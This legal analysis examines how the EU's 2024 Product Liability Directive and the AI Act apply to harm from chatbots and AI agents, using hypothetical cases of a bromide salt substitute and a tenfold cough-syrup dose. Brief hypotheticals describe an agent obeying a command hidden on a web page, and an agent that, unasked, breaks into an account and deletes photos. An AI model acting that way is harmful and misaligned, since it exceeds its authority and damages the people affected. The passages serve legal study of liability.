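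The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. He told them he had read that bromide could replace chloride, which they thought probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test makes the man's account more credible but does not prove what he read.

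Those versions of ChatGPT came out long before the 2024 Directive applied. Suppose instead that in 2028 a woman in Spain uses a chatbot that its maker placed on the market after the Directive began to apply. She wants to give up table salt, and the chatbot suggests sodium bromide. She orders a bag, seasons her food with it for three months and is admitted to hospital with psychosis. She sues the maker, and the court accepts that a chatbot's answer can be evidence of defective software.

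The damage is the easiest part to prove. Her blood test and diagnosis show a personal injury, and her payslips show how much income she lost.

Next, she asks for disclosure. She has her medical records and the receipt for the bromide, but she has deleted her copy of the conversation. Her claim would probably still be plausible if an expert asked the chatbot similar questions and it suggested bromide again. She requests the company's log of the conversation, its tests on questions about eating chemicals, and any complaints that mention bromide. The company can hardly dismiss the request for complaints as a speculative search, since doctors had published a case three years earlier. In return, the company asks for her medical history and her other conversations about diet.

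If the company has the log and refuses to hand it over, the court must presume a defect. If the company complies, her case depends largely on what she asked. Suppose the log shows that she asked what she could sprinkle on her food instead of salt, and the chatbot recommended sodium bromide. That recommendation contradicts settled medical knowledge, so she has a strong argument that the answer was an obvious malfunction.

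Her case is weaker if she asked only what can replace chloride, because bromide could be a correct answer for some purposes and a chemist might mention it too. She would have to argue that a safe chatbot would have asked what the substitute was for, or warned her not to eat bromide. The case report helps her, because its authors presume that a medical professional would have asked about the purpose, and they think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. The rest of the log could be decisive, because if she had written about her diet a few messages earlier, the chatbot already had the context it needed.

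She might also rely on Article 10(4), but a clear log could count against her. The judge can read the answer, and a toxicologist can explain the danger, so proof may not be excessively difficult. She would have a better chance if the log no longer existed and nobody could tell which version of the model had answered. Article 10(4) refers to difficulties "in particular" from technical or scientific complexity, so other causes, such as missing records, may also count. She would still have to show that a defect was likely.

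To prove causation, she must connect the answer to the purchase and the bromide to her illness. The timing supports her if she placed the order the day after the conversation, but the claim fails if she placed it a week before. The medical evidence is strong if her bromide level was very high and her symptoms improved as it fell. Once she has established the defect, the presumption of causation in Article 10(3) should also help her, since bromide poisoning is the typical result of advice to eat bromide. The company could try to rebut the presumption by finding another source of the bromide. Some supplements, sedatives and large amounts of a common cough medicine have also caused bromide poisoning, according to the case report.

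If the defect is a missing warning, the company can argue that the woman in this example would have ignored one. That argument might be strong against someone like the man in the case report, who distilled his own water, followed an extremely restrictive diet and regarded the bromide as a personal experiment. But she wanted only a safer salt, so a court could more easily believe that a clear warning would have stopped her.

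The company will probably also cite its terms of use. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the real case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to terms stating that the service is not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition and that users should not rely on its output as their only source of factual information. But the woman could not have learned from such general terms that this particular answer was dangerous. A label on the bag saying that the contents were not for human consumption would help the company more, because under Article 13(2) the court could reduce or refuse compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage.

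If a court decides instead that the chatbot's answer is merely information, her claim fails because she cannot prove a defect. She can still show that she was poisoned and that she followed the chatbot's advice, but the wrong advice no longer counts as evidence that the software was defective. Article 10 does not help, because its presumptions replace missing facts and cannot change what the law treats as a defect. The court might refuse disclosure at the start, on the ground that a claim with no legal basis is not plausible. She could still sue for negligence, but without the help of Articles 9 and 10.

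## Who pays under the 2024 Directive, and what defences they have

A claimant who can prove the damage, the defect and the causal link still needs a defendant who is liable and can afford to pay. Several companies may have helped build the chatbot that told a parent to give a child ten times the right dose of cough syrup. Suppose a laboratory in California developed the general-purpose model, and a Dutch firm fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a smaller set of examples, here questions about medicines. A German pharmacy chain then built the result into a chatbot that carries the chain's name. The child is the injured person, and the parent sues on the child's behalf.

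### Manufacturers, importers and representatives

The pharmacy chain is the simplest defendant. Under Article 4(10) of the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has somebody else design or make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. The chain therefore counts as the manufacturer even if an outside agency wrote all the code. Under Article 8(1), it is liable for the whole chatbot, including a defective model that it chose to build in. Wagner reads the directive as exempting developers who help create a product but do not place it on the market themselves, so the agency may escape liability.

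The laboratory is the manufacturer of a component, and it is liable if its model made the chatbot defective. It is not responsible for the chatbot's other parts, such as a dosage table that the chain typed in wrongly. The model must also have been integrated into the chatbot within the "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to the integration of a component, or if it can supply updates. Wagner thinks this condition protects suppliers too, so a laboratory would not be liable for an app whose developer connected to its model without permission. A laboratory that sells access to its model has clearly given permission.

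Users sometimes add components themselves. A parent might connect the chatbot to another company's calendar app, which then schedules the doses wrongly. Under recital 18, the pharmacy chain does not consent to such a connection merely by making it technically possible or recommending certain brands. The parent may then have to sue the maker of the calendar app, which is itself a product.

A German judgment may be hard to enforce in California, so Article 8 adds European defendants when a manufacturer is based outside the EU. One is the importer, meaning whoever places a product from a non-EU country on the EU market. This definition is harder to apply to a model that never leaves a Californian data centre than to physical goods. If the model's developer sells access directly to European customers, there may be no separate importer. A European reseller that was the first to offer the model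 in the EU is more likely to qualify as one.

The authorised representative may be more useful to claimants. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI Act guidelines, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The 2024 Directive makes a manufacturer's authorised representative liable, and defines one as a person in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. A representative under the AI Act fits that definition, although its tasks are mostly paperwork and contact with regulators. A small compliance firm acting as representative could therefore owe the child full compensation for a model it has never tested. Wagner notes that such a claim is worth only what the representative can pay.

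If the injured person cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, Article 8(3) can make a distributor liable, such as a shop that resells chatbot subscriptions. The distributor has one month from the injured person's request to name a liable company in the EU or its own supplier, and is liable itself if it does not. In Wagner's view, naming a supplier outside the EU should not be enough, because the injured person would still have nobody to sue in Europe. Online platforms can also be liable in this way under certain conditions.

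### Dividing the cost

Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the child can claim the full sum from any one of them. Suppose the damage is €90,000 and the model caused the error. If the parent sues only the pharmacy chain, the chain must pay the whole amount. Article 14 then gives it a right of recourse, so it can try to recover some or all of the money from the laboratory, but how the companies divide the cost depends on national law.

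Contracts between the companies can shift much of the loss. If the laboratory's contract limits its liability to the €5,000 that the chain paid in fees, and national law upholds that limit, the chain bears the other €85,000. The directive does not prohibit such a term, because its ban on limiting liability protects only injured people. Bertuzzi warned that small businesses might end up paying for defects that a large supplier caused. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter advised software developers to negotiate indemnities (promises by the other company to cover certain losses) and to consider insurance for the rest.

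Article 12(2) expressly allows a manufacturer that builds software into its product to agree not to seek recourse from the software's maker, if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. Under EU rules, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The Dutch firm might qualify with 20 employees, but not if it belongs to a large technology group, because the staff and finances of related companies count too. The child can still sue the Dutch firm, whatever the firm has agreed with the pharmacy chain.

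Bertuzzi reported that large AI companies might ask their customers for the same waiver. The directive does not settle whether they can obtain it. A customer could argue that Article 12(2) would be pointless if companies of any size could obtain a waiver, while an AI company could reply that Article 14 leaves recourse to national law. The AI company's argument seems slightly stronger, since nothing in the directive expressly forbids such an agreement between two businesses.

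### When fine-tuning creates a new manufacturer

If the Dutch firm sells the fine-tuned model under its own name, it is a manufacturer however little it changed the model. If it doesn't put its name on the model, its status is less clear. Article 8(2) treats a person as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then make it available on the market or put it into service. Recital 39 exempts companies that carry out repairs or other work that doesn't substantially modify the product.

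Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in the relevant product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, the modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing hazard or increases the level of risk.

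The condition about foresight has the awkward effect that a laboratory could gain a co-defendant by assessing fewer risks. If the laboratory's risk assessment discussed customers who fine-tune the model to give medical advice, the Dutch firm can argue that its change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. If the laboratory never considered the possibility, the firm is more likely to count as a manufacturer. The laboratory would gain little overall, however, because a court can still take reasonably foreseeable uses into account when it decides whether the laboratory's own model was defective.

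Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, prefer the first definition. They argue that the AI Act is the relevant product safety law for AI, so its concept of substantial modification should also apply to product liability. Anyone whose changes make them a new provider under the AI Act would then be a new manufacturer under the 2024 Directive, if they also meet the other conditions in Article 8(2). This would spare companies from applying two tests to the same change. But the AI Act's definition concerns AI systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to general-purpose models only by analogy. A court might reject that step and use the second definition instead.

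The choice matters because the Commission has adopted a very high threshold for the AI Act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the laboratory used 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train its model, the Dutch firm would have to use more than 10²⁵ to cross the threshold. If its fine-tuning took 10²⁰ operations, it used only a hundred-thousandth of the threshold amount.

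Computing power is a poor measure of danger because, as Hacker and Holweg point out, even a little fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. They would keep the Commission's threshold but add "consequence scanning", a short, structured check for new or greater risks. A company would become a provider if its modification crossed the threshold or created major risks. The table shows how the two approaches apply to some common changes.

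| Change | Crosses the computing threshold? | Hacker and Holweg's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions for the model | No, because it involves no training | Usually insubstantial, unless the instructions create a major risk |
| Letting the model look up company documents | No, because it normally involves no training | Usually insubstantial |
| Brief fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data | Almost never | Usually insubstantial |
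| Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, but leaving out signs of psychological distress | Possibly | Typically substantial, because it may give suicidal users harmful advice |

For liability, a test based on risk fits the 2024 Directive much better than one based on computing power. The second definition in Article 4(18) is about hazards, and Wagner would treat any change that affects the safety of even part of a product as substantial. The European Commission also says in its FAQ that the guidelines are not legally binding and apply only to the AI Act. The Dutch firm therefore cannot assume that using little computing power protects it from the child's claim. If the firm trained the model to answer every question about doses confidently, and the model stopped telling parents to check the leaflet, the firm has probably made a substantial modification.

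The firm must also have acted outside the laboratory's control. Many laboratories let customers fine-tune models on the laboratory's own computers. A laboratory that sells this service authorises the modifications and so remains liable for defects they introduce. Wagner compares it to a carmaker that works with specialist tuning companies. A laboratory that publishes a model under a licence allowing anyone to modify it has also given permission in a sense, but it doesn't know who will modify the model or how. Holding it liable for every stranger's version would depend on a very broad reading of control, and courts may well require more specific consent.

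A firm that becomes a manufacturer by modifying a product can avoid liability under Article 11(1)(g) if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This is straightforward if a garage changes a car's engine and the brakes fail. But fine-tuning normally adjusts numbers that influence all of a model's answers, so it leaves hardly any part of the model unaffected.

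Hacker and Holweg suggest a more practical test, putting the same question to the original model. Suppose an expert asks each version about the cough syrup 10,000 times. If the original recommends the tenfold dose 30 times and the fine-tuned version 31 times, the error probably came from the laboratory's original model. If the original does so once and the fine-tuned version 31 times, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. If the original does so 15 times and the fine-tuned version 31 times, both companies may have contributed, and the child could claim full compensation from either. The test works only if somebody has kept a copy of the original model, so a firm that fine-tunes models would be wise to keep one.

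The law treats a substantially modified product as new, so the ten-year period after which claims lapse starts again. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal publication, notes that such a change can also bring an older product under the 2024 Directive. Under recital 40, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can substantially modify a product, and the new product counts as reaching the market when the change occurs.

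### Free and open models

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and pass on. A student who trains a small model to recognise mushrooms and publishes it as open source, as a hobby, is therefore not liable under the directive if a hiker relies on it and eats a death cap.

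The exclusion is less certain for a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Giving the weights away does not by itself make the activity non-commercial, because Article 4(7) covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. Under recital 14, the directive also applies if users provide personal data in exchange for the software, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Giving away weights to attract customers to a paid cloud service also looks commercial, much like giving away products in a sponsoring campaign, which recital 26 treats as commercial. A non-profit research institute that publishes the same weights has a much better chance of being exempt.

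The company must also show that its model is free and open-source software. Many published models come without the training data or the code used to train them, and some licences forbid certain uses. The AI Act's own open-source exemptions apply only if the licence lets everyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. That test does not bind a court applying the 2024 Directive, but a company whose model fails it will probably struggle to show that the model meets the description in recital 14.

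The third case is a business that builds a free model into a paid product. If the pharmacy chain downloads the student's mushroom model and adds it to an app for hikers, recital 15 makes the chain, but not the student, liable for defects in the model. Wagner concludes that the exclusion protects hobby developers, not open-source software as such. Since the student is not liable under Article 8, the chain has nobody to share the cost with.

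### Defences for a model that keeps changing

Article 11 lists the defences, which the company has to prove. Most of them come from the 1985 Directive, which was written for products that stayed the same after leaving the factory. A hosted model, by contrast, runs on its maker's computers and changes with frequent updates.

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A laboratory that offers a chatbot to Europeans cannot use this defence, even if the chatbot is free or labelled "experimental". It also cannot use the defence for a trial on 1% of its public users by calling the trial internal testing. Recital 49 protects a manufacturer if someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will, so a laboratory would have a defence if a thief stole an unreleased model and published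 it.

Harm during genuine internal testing is a harder case. Suppose an unreleased agent in the laboratory's Berlin office breaks into a stranger's online account and deletes her photos. The laboratory has not placed the agent on the market, but a company can also put a product into service by using it for the first time in the EU in the course of business. The definition of a manufacturer includes those who develop a product for their own use. If the Berlin staff used the agent for their everyday work, the defence should fail. If they were only testing it, the laboratory has a stronger case, because a test is arguably only a step towards use. If the test took place in California, nobody used the agent in the EU, even if the stranger lives in Lyon, and she would have to rely on other laws, such as negligence.

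The laboratory cannot win that dispute just by showing that the agent never left its own computers. In *Veedfald*, one hospital made the defective fluid for a donor kidney for another hospital run by the same county authority. The Court of Justice treated the fluid as put into circulation even though it never left that authority's control.

Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. A bottler can use this defence if a shop assistant cracked the bottle. But Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect comes from software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so the laboratory has control for as long as it hosts the model. Suppose the model gives correct doses in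 January, an update in April makes it confuse millilitres with teaspoons, and the child is poisoned in June. The laboratory cannot defend itself by showing that the model was safe in January.

The pharmacy chain is in a similar position, though it may not have known about the April update. It agreed to let the laboratory supply the model, and consent is enough for control. Recital 50 gives the example of a television sold with the promise of a video app, which the buyer later downloads from another company. The television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the app alongside the app's maker. The chain could reduce its risk by insisting on a fixed version of the model and testing each new version before switching.

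Scévole de Cazotte, of the Institute for Legal Reform, told Bertuzzi that this concept of control ignores the nature of software, which companies keep developing and customers use in many different ways. The objection has some force for the chain, which pays for changes it did not make, but little for the laboratory, which writes each update and can test it before release or withdraw it afterwards.

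The directive is less consistent about whether a manufacturer must supply updates. Under recital 51, it imposes no such obligation, but a manufacturer loses its defence if the product becomes unsafe for lack of an update. Wagner considers this an implied duty to update, and the distinction seems to make little practical difference to a company facing a claim. Someone who publishes weights for download has a better argument than the host of a model, because the publisher can release a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Recital 51 treats the owner's failure to install an update as outside the manufacturer's control.

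A company can also defend itself by proving that complying with the law caused the defect. Recital 49 requires the legal rule to be "precisely the reason" for the defect. Suppose data protection law obliges the laboratory to delete a user's medical history, and the chatbot, which no longer has a record of her allergy, recommends penicillin. The defence should fail, because the law did not prevent the chatbot from asking about allergies. In Wagner's view, general compliance with the AI Act does not protect a company either. Many of that act's requirements are broad and procedural, and a company can meet them in both safe and unsafe ways.

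### Whether a hallucination can be undiscoverable

Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development risk defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered, although member states may depart from it in some cases. Recital 52 sets the standard as the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company can't use the defence just because its own engineers were unaware of a problem described in a published paper.

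The article refers both to the time when the product reached the market and to the period when the manufacturer controlled it. A laboratory might argue that it can choose the earlier date, when people knew less. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. That standard is more sensible for a hosted model, because its maker can still correct flaws discovered after launch.

Developers know that language models hallucinate. To use the defence, a developer would therefore have to argue that the relevant defect is narrower, such as a tendency to recommend sodium bromide as table salt, and that nobody could have predicted that mistake. An English court rejected a similar argument under the 1985 Directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Doctors knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but at first they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence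 did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag. The decision does not bind courts in the EU, but its reasoning applies well to hallucinations, since developers know the risk and release the models anyway.

Even the narrower defect is often discoverable. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 questions about children's doses. A tester who asks 1,000 such questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, but with 30,000 questions that chance falls to about 5%. A computer can ask that many questions and compare the answers with a medical database, so the laboratory cannot easily claim that the state of knowledge prevented the discovery. It might reply that testing every subject so thoroughly would cost too much. Cost may matter when a court decides whether the model was defective, but this defence concerns what anyone could have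 discovered.

The defence is more plausible for a new type of failure. The first companies whose models became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task could perhaps have argued that no researcher had yet described this effect. They would still have had to explain why ordinary tests of the finished model would not have revealed its behaviour. Once someone publishes the effect or users report it, a company can no longer use the defence for a model it can still correct. A hallucination about medicine is therefore very unlikely to qualify. The company would do better to argue that the public must accept some errors, so the model was never defective.

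### The app maker's design and instructions

Article 11(1)(f) gives component manufacturers their own defence. The laboratory is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the chatbot's design or to instructions the pharmacy chain gave the laboratory. Bertuzzi mentioned this as the first defence model providers might try.

If the chain switched off the model's medical safeguards and told it never to send customers to a doctor, the laboratory would have a good defence, provided the model gives safe answers without those changes. Hacker and Holweg would generally not hold the original developer liable for risks that arise solely from a customer's use of the model, unless the developer failed to provide adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations. For example, a laboratory that knew its model confused kilograms with pounds and did not tell its customers would struggle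 to blame the chain for asking the model about children's weights.

Often both companies will have contributed to the harm. The chain may have written careless instructions, and the model may have followed them when a safer one would have refused. The laboratory could then argue that the defect is attributable to the chain's design, while the parent argues that the model was itself defective. A court should allow the defence only if the chain's choices explain the defect, because otherwise any imperfect instruction would excuse a dangerous model. The defence also does not help a laboratory sued over its own chatbot, since it designed both the model and the product.

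### Terms of service, attackers and careless users

AI companies' terms of service often state that customers use the product at their own risk, or cap the company's liability at a small fixed sum. Article 15 makes such terms ineffective against an injured person who claims under the directive, and national law may not limit this liability either. Without this rule, nearly every company could avoid the directive by adding a sentence that few customers read, although the child in the cough syrup case never accepted any terms.

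A company cannot reduce the compensation because someone else helped to cause the harm. If an attacker hides a command on a web page and an agent obeys it and deletes a family's photos, Article 13(1) requires the agent's maker to compensate the family in full, provided they prove that the agent was defective. An attack that even a very safe agent could not have resisted might not show a defect. If the maker has to pay, it can try to recover the money from the attacker, if the attacker can be found.

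Under Article 13(2), national courts decide how far an injured person's own fault reduces their compensation. Suppose a chatbot tells a hiker that a mushroom is edible but that he should show it to an expert first. He eats it without doing so and suffers €50,000 in damage. A court that considers him 30% responsible would award €35,000. Courts should be slower to blame someone who simply believed a confident answer, especially if the company advertised the chatbot as an expert. Recital 55 also mentions people who negligently fail to install a safety update, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install.

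In the cough syrup case, the company will probably argue that the parent should have read the leaflet in the box. But the child is the injured person, and Article 13(2) covers only the fault of the injured person and of people for whom the injured person is responsible. A small child is not responsible for a parent, so the parent counts as a third party. Under Article 13(1), the child should therefore receive full compensation even if the parent was careless. Whether the company can then recover part of the money from the parent depends on national law.

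## The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models as evidence of defect, 2025 to 2026

Under Article 10(2)(b) of the 2024 Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory product safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage suffered. The parent in the cough syrup case might therefore not have to explain why the model got the dose wrong if the laboratory that made it had broken the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but it is unsettled whether these are safety requirements of that kind, because most of them serve to inform regulators and other businesses or to prevent harm on a very large scale.

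### What model providers owe

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the model's training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform businesses that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

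According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company could therefore launch a chatbot in early 2027 that falls under the 2024 Directive but runs on an older model whose provider does not yet have to comply with Article 53. A customer injured by that chatbot could not rely on a breach of Article 53 as evidence of defect.

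Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training the laboratory's model took 3 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies.

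The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce that risk. It must also record serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that run it from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such risks, including loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials.

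### The Code of Practice and the AI Office's powers

Articles 53 and 55 leave many details open, such as how many tests are enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. A provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, and one that does not sign must show another adequate way of complying. Most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

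Nobody could enforce the duties for the first year, until the AI Office received its powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office has sole authority over the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice and the formal powers as a fallback.

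The AI Office began to use those powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

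A person injured by a model receives no money from a fine. They can use the AI Office's online complaint tool to report an AI system that the Office supervises, but they have to sue in a national court for compensation.

### Whether the duties are product safety requirements

The 2024 Directive does not define a "mandatory product safety requirement". Claimants can point out that the AI Act aims for a high level of health and safety protection, and that Hacker and Holweg treat it as the product safety law for AI. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act are certainly mandatory, since the AI Office can fine a provider for breaching them.

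Defendants have a good argument, based on the wording, against applying the presumption. It applies if "the product does not comply" with a requirement, but Articles 53 and 55 mostly regulate the provider's conduct. They set no maximum error rate for medicine doses, for example, and a model gives the same answers whether or not its provider has a copyright policy.

That argument goes too far if it excludes every duty on a provider. Traditional safety laws also require makers to do things such as supply instructions. Selling a chainsaw without the required instructions breaches the law even if nothing is wrong with the saw. A court could instead ask whether performing the duty would have made the product safer or helped somebody use it safely.

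The technical documentation does poorly on that test because the laboratory writes it for regulators. It only describes the product, which weakens any comparison a claimant might draw with logging, a function of the product whose absence can lead to the presumption under recital 46 of the 2024 Directive. A laboratory without test records will still find it hard to rebut any other presumption against it.

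Among the Article 53 duties, a breach of the duty to inform businesses that build on the model is the strongest candidate for evidence of defect. Suppose a laboratory's own tests show that its model confuses millilitres with teaspoons, but the laboratory leaves this out of the information it gives a pharmacy chain. The chain, unaware of the problem, adds no check on doses. The omission is like a missing instruction for a component, and the chain could have used the information to prevent the resulting overdose.

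Safety information sent to a business can also protect consumers. The instructions that the maker of a car part sends to the carmaker, for example, protect the driver. This weakens the objection the laboratory would raise, that the duty exists to help other businesses understand the model and meet their own obligations under the AI Act, not to protect children from overdoses. The omission must still relate to the harm. If the laboratory told the chain about the confusion over units but left out the model's release date, it would have breached Article 53, but the breach would have nothing to do with the child's poisoning.

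The copyright policy and the training summary do not qualify because both mainly serve authors and other rights holders, whose losses the 2024 Directive does not cover. The summary may still help a claimant a little by narrowing a request for documents. If it lists a home remedies website, for example, the claimant can ask for documents about that source instead of all the training data.

### One injured person and a large-scale risk

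Article 55 fits the idea of a safety requirement much better, because a provider that reduces a risk normally changes the model or adds safeguards. But Article 10(2)(b) also requires that the rule be intended to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. This is difficult to show because the legislators wrote Article 55 with mass harm in mind, and the claimant is usually a single injured person.

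A claimant should be able to rely on Article 55 if the injury is one instance of a systemic risk, even if only one person was hurt. A rule that requires fire doors on ferries is meant to prevent disasters, but a single passenger burned by a fire that spread through a missing door has still suffered the harm the rule was meant to prevent. A passenger who slips on the stairs could not rely on the same rule, because it was not meant to prevent falls.

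The AI Act's definition of a serious incident supports this reading, since it includes incidents that lead to one person's death or serious harm to one person's health. The legislators evidently thought individual injuries mattered under Article 55, at least as a sign of wider danger.

The Court of Justice has also read rules with broad public aims as protecting individuals. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), it held that EU rules on vehicle approval and emissions, whose aims include clean air, also protect the individual buyer of a car with an illegal device that weakens its emission controls. The Court relied on the certificate of conformity that comes with each car and assures the buyer that the car meets the rules. But chatbot users receive no such certificate under Article 55, so a defendant can argue that the provider answers only to the AI Office.

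Even if the Court of Justice rejected that argument, many claimants would fail because the risk that harmed them falls outside the definition of systemic risk. The tenfold dose of cough syrup is the clearest example. A model that misstates doses may injure many people, but the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because weaker ones make the same mistake, probably more often. The laboratory could have a perfect programme for systemic risks without testing the model on children's medicines.

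A claimant has a better case if an advanced agent, without being asked, breaks into her online account and erases her photos. Loss of control and cyber offence are both on the Commission's list. If the laboratory skipped the evaluation that would have revealed this behaviour, her loss is a small example of the harm Article 55 is meant to prevent.

The suicide and psychosis cases fall between the two. Harmful manipulation is also on the list, and a chatbot that talks to millions of people could affect many vulnerable users in the same way. A family would have to show that the chatbot's behaviour amounted to manipulation at scale. A company could reply that excessive agreement with a troubled user is a design fault that ordinary models share, and does not come from advanced capabilities.

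A breach of the duty to report incidents can help the parent only if it came before the child's poisoning, because a later failure to report cannot have contributed to it. If the laboratory concealed three earlier poisonings, the parent can argue that reporting them would have led the AI Office to act in time, but this argument is difficult because it depends on what the regulator would have done. A breach of the cybersecurity duty may help if an attacker exploited weak protection to alter the model, but not if nobody had tampered with it.

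The table gives the likely result for each duty. No court has yet ruled on any of them.

| Duty | Could a breach trigger the presumption? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Probably not | Regulators use it, and it doesn't affect the model's answers |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Yes, in some cases | It can work like safety instructions for a component |
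| Copyright policy | No | It protects rights holders |
| Training summary | No | It mainly serves rights holders |
| Evaluation and risk mitigation | Yes, in some cases | The injury must be an instance of a systemic risk |
| Incident reporting | Rarely | Only earlier unreported incidents could matter |
| Cybersecurity | Yes, in some cases | An attacker must have exploited the weakness |

### What a breach of the Code proves

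A breach of the Code of Practice cannot trigger the presumption of defectiveness by itself, because the Code is voluntary and Article 10(2)(b) requires a rule "laid down in Union or national law". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms in a recital that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity.

The Code can still help a claimant prove a breach of the AI Act. Suppose the laboratory signed the Code and promised to have outside experts test its model for a certain danger, but released the model without those tests. It can no longer rely on the Code to show that it met Article 55, so it has to explain what it did instead. If it has no good explanation, the court may find a breach of Article 55, which is mandatory.

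The Code is also evidence of what careful companies consider feasible. If most leading providers have agreed to a precaution, a court can more easily conclude that the public is entitled to expect it. This should apply to non-signatories too, because otherwise a company could lower the standard for itself by refusing to sign. A signatory may reply that it promised more than safety requires, and that courts will discourage companies from signing if they treat every promise as a legal minimum. A court should therefore consider the purpose of the particular commitment.

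Breaches of some commitments are weak evidence that a particular product is defective. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, under which a provider allocates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. A provider's failure to assign risk ownership might support a negligence claim, but it would not show that the provider's chatbot was unsafe.

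### High-risk systems and the postponement

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems suit the presumption far better. They apply to AI in sensitive uses, such as deciding which emergency patients doctors see first. They also apply to AI that is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. These systems must be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, keep logs, and allow a person to oversee them. They also need instructions and a risk management process that covers dangers to health and safety.

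The AI Act's high-risk requirements largely apply to the product itself, and they protect individuals. If a high-risk app calculates insulin doses far less accurately than Article 15 requires and a patient collapses, the injury closely matches the risk the rule addresses. The EU's amending regulation describes the high-risk requirements as addressing unpredictable model behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack, among other risks, and as complementing older product safety laws.

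However, the same regulation postponed them. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows a delay from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement did not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

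The AI Act rules that would help claimants most take effect in two groups. The 2024 Directive starts to apply almost a year before the first group and about twenty months before the second. A court cannot treat a rule as mandatory before it applies. A claimant might still cite the text as evidence of what the public can expect, since companies have been able to read it since 2024. A defendant would answer that the legislators thought compliance was not yet practicable.

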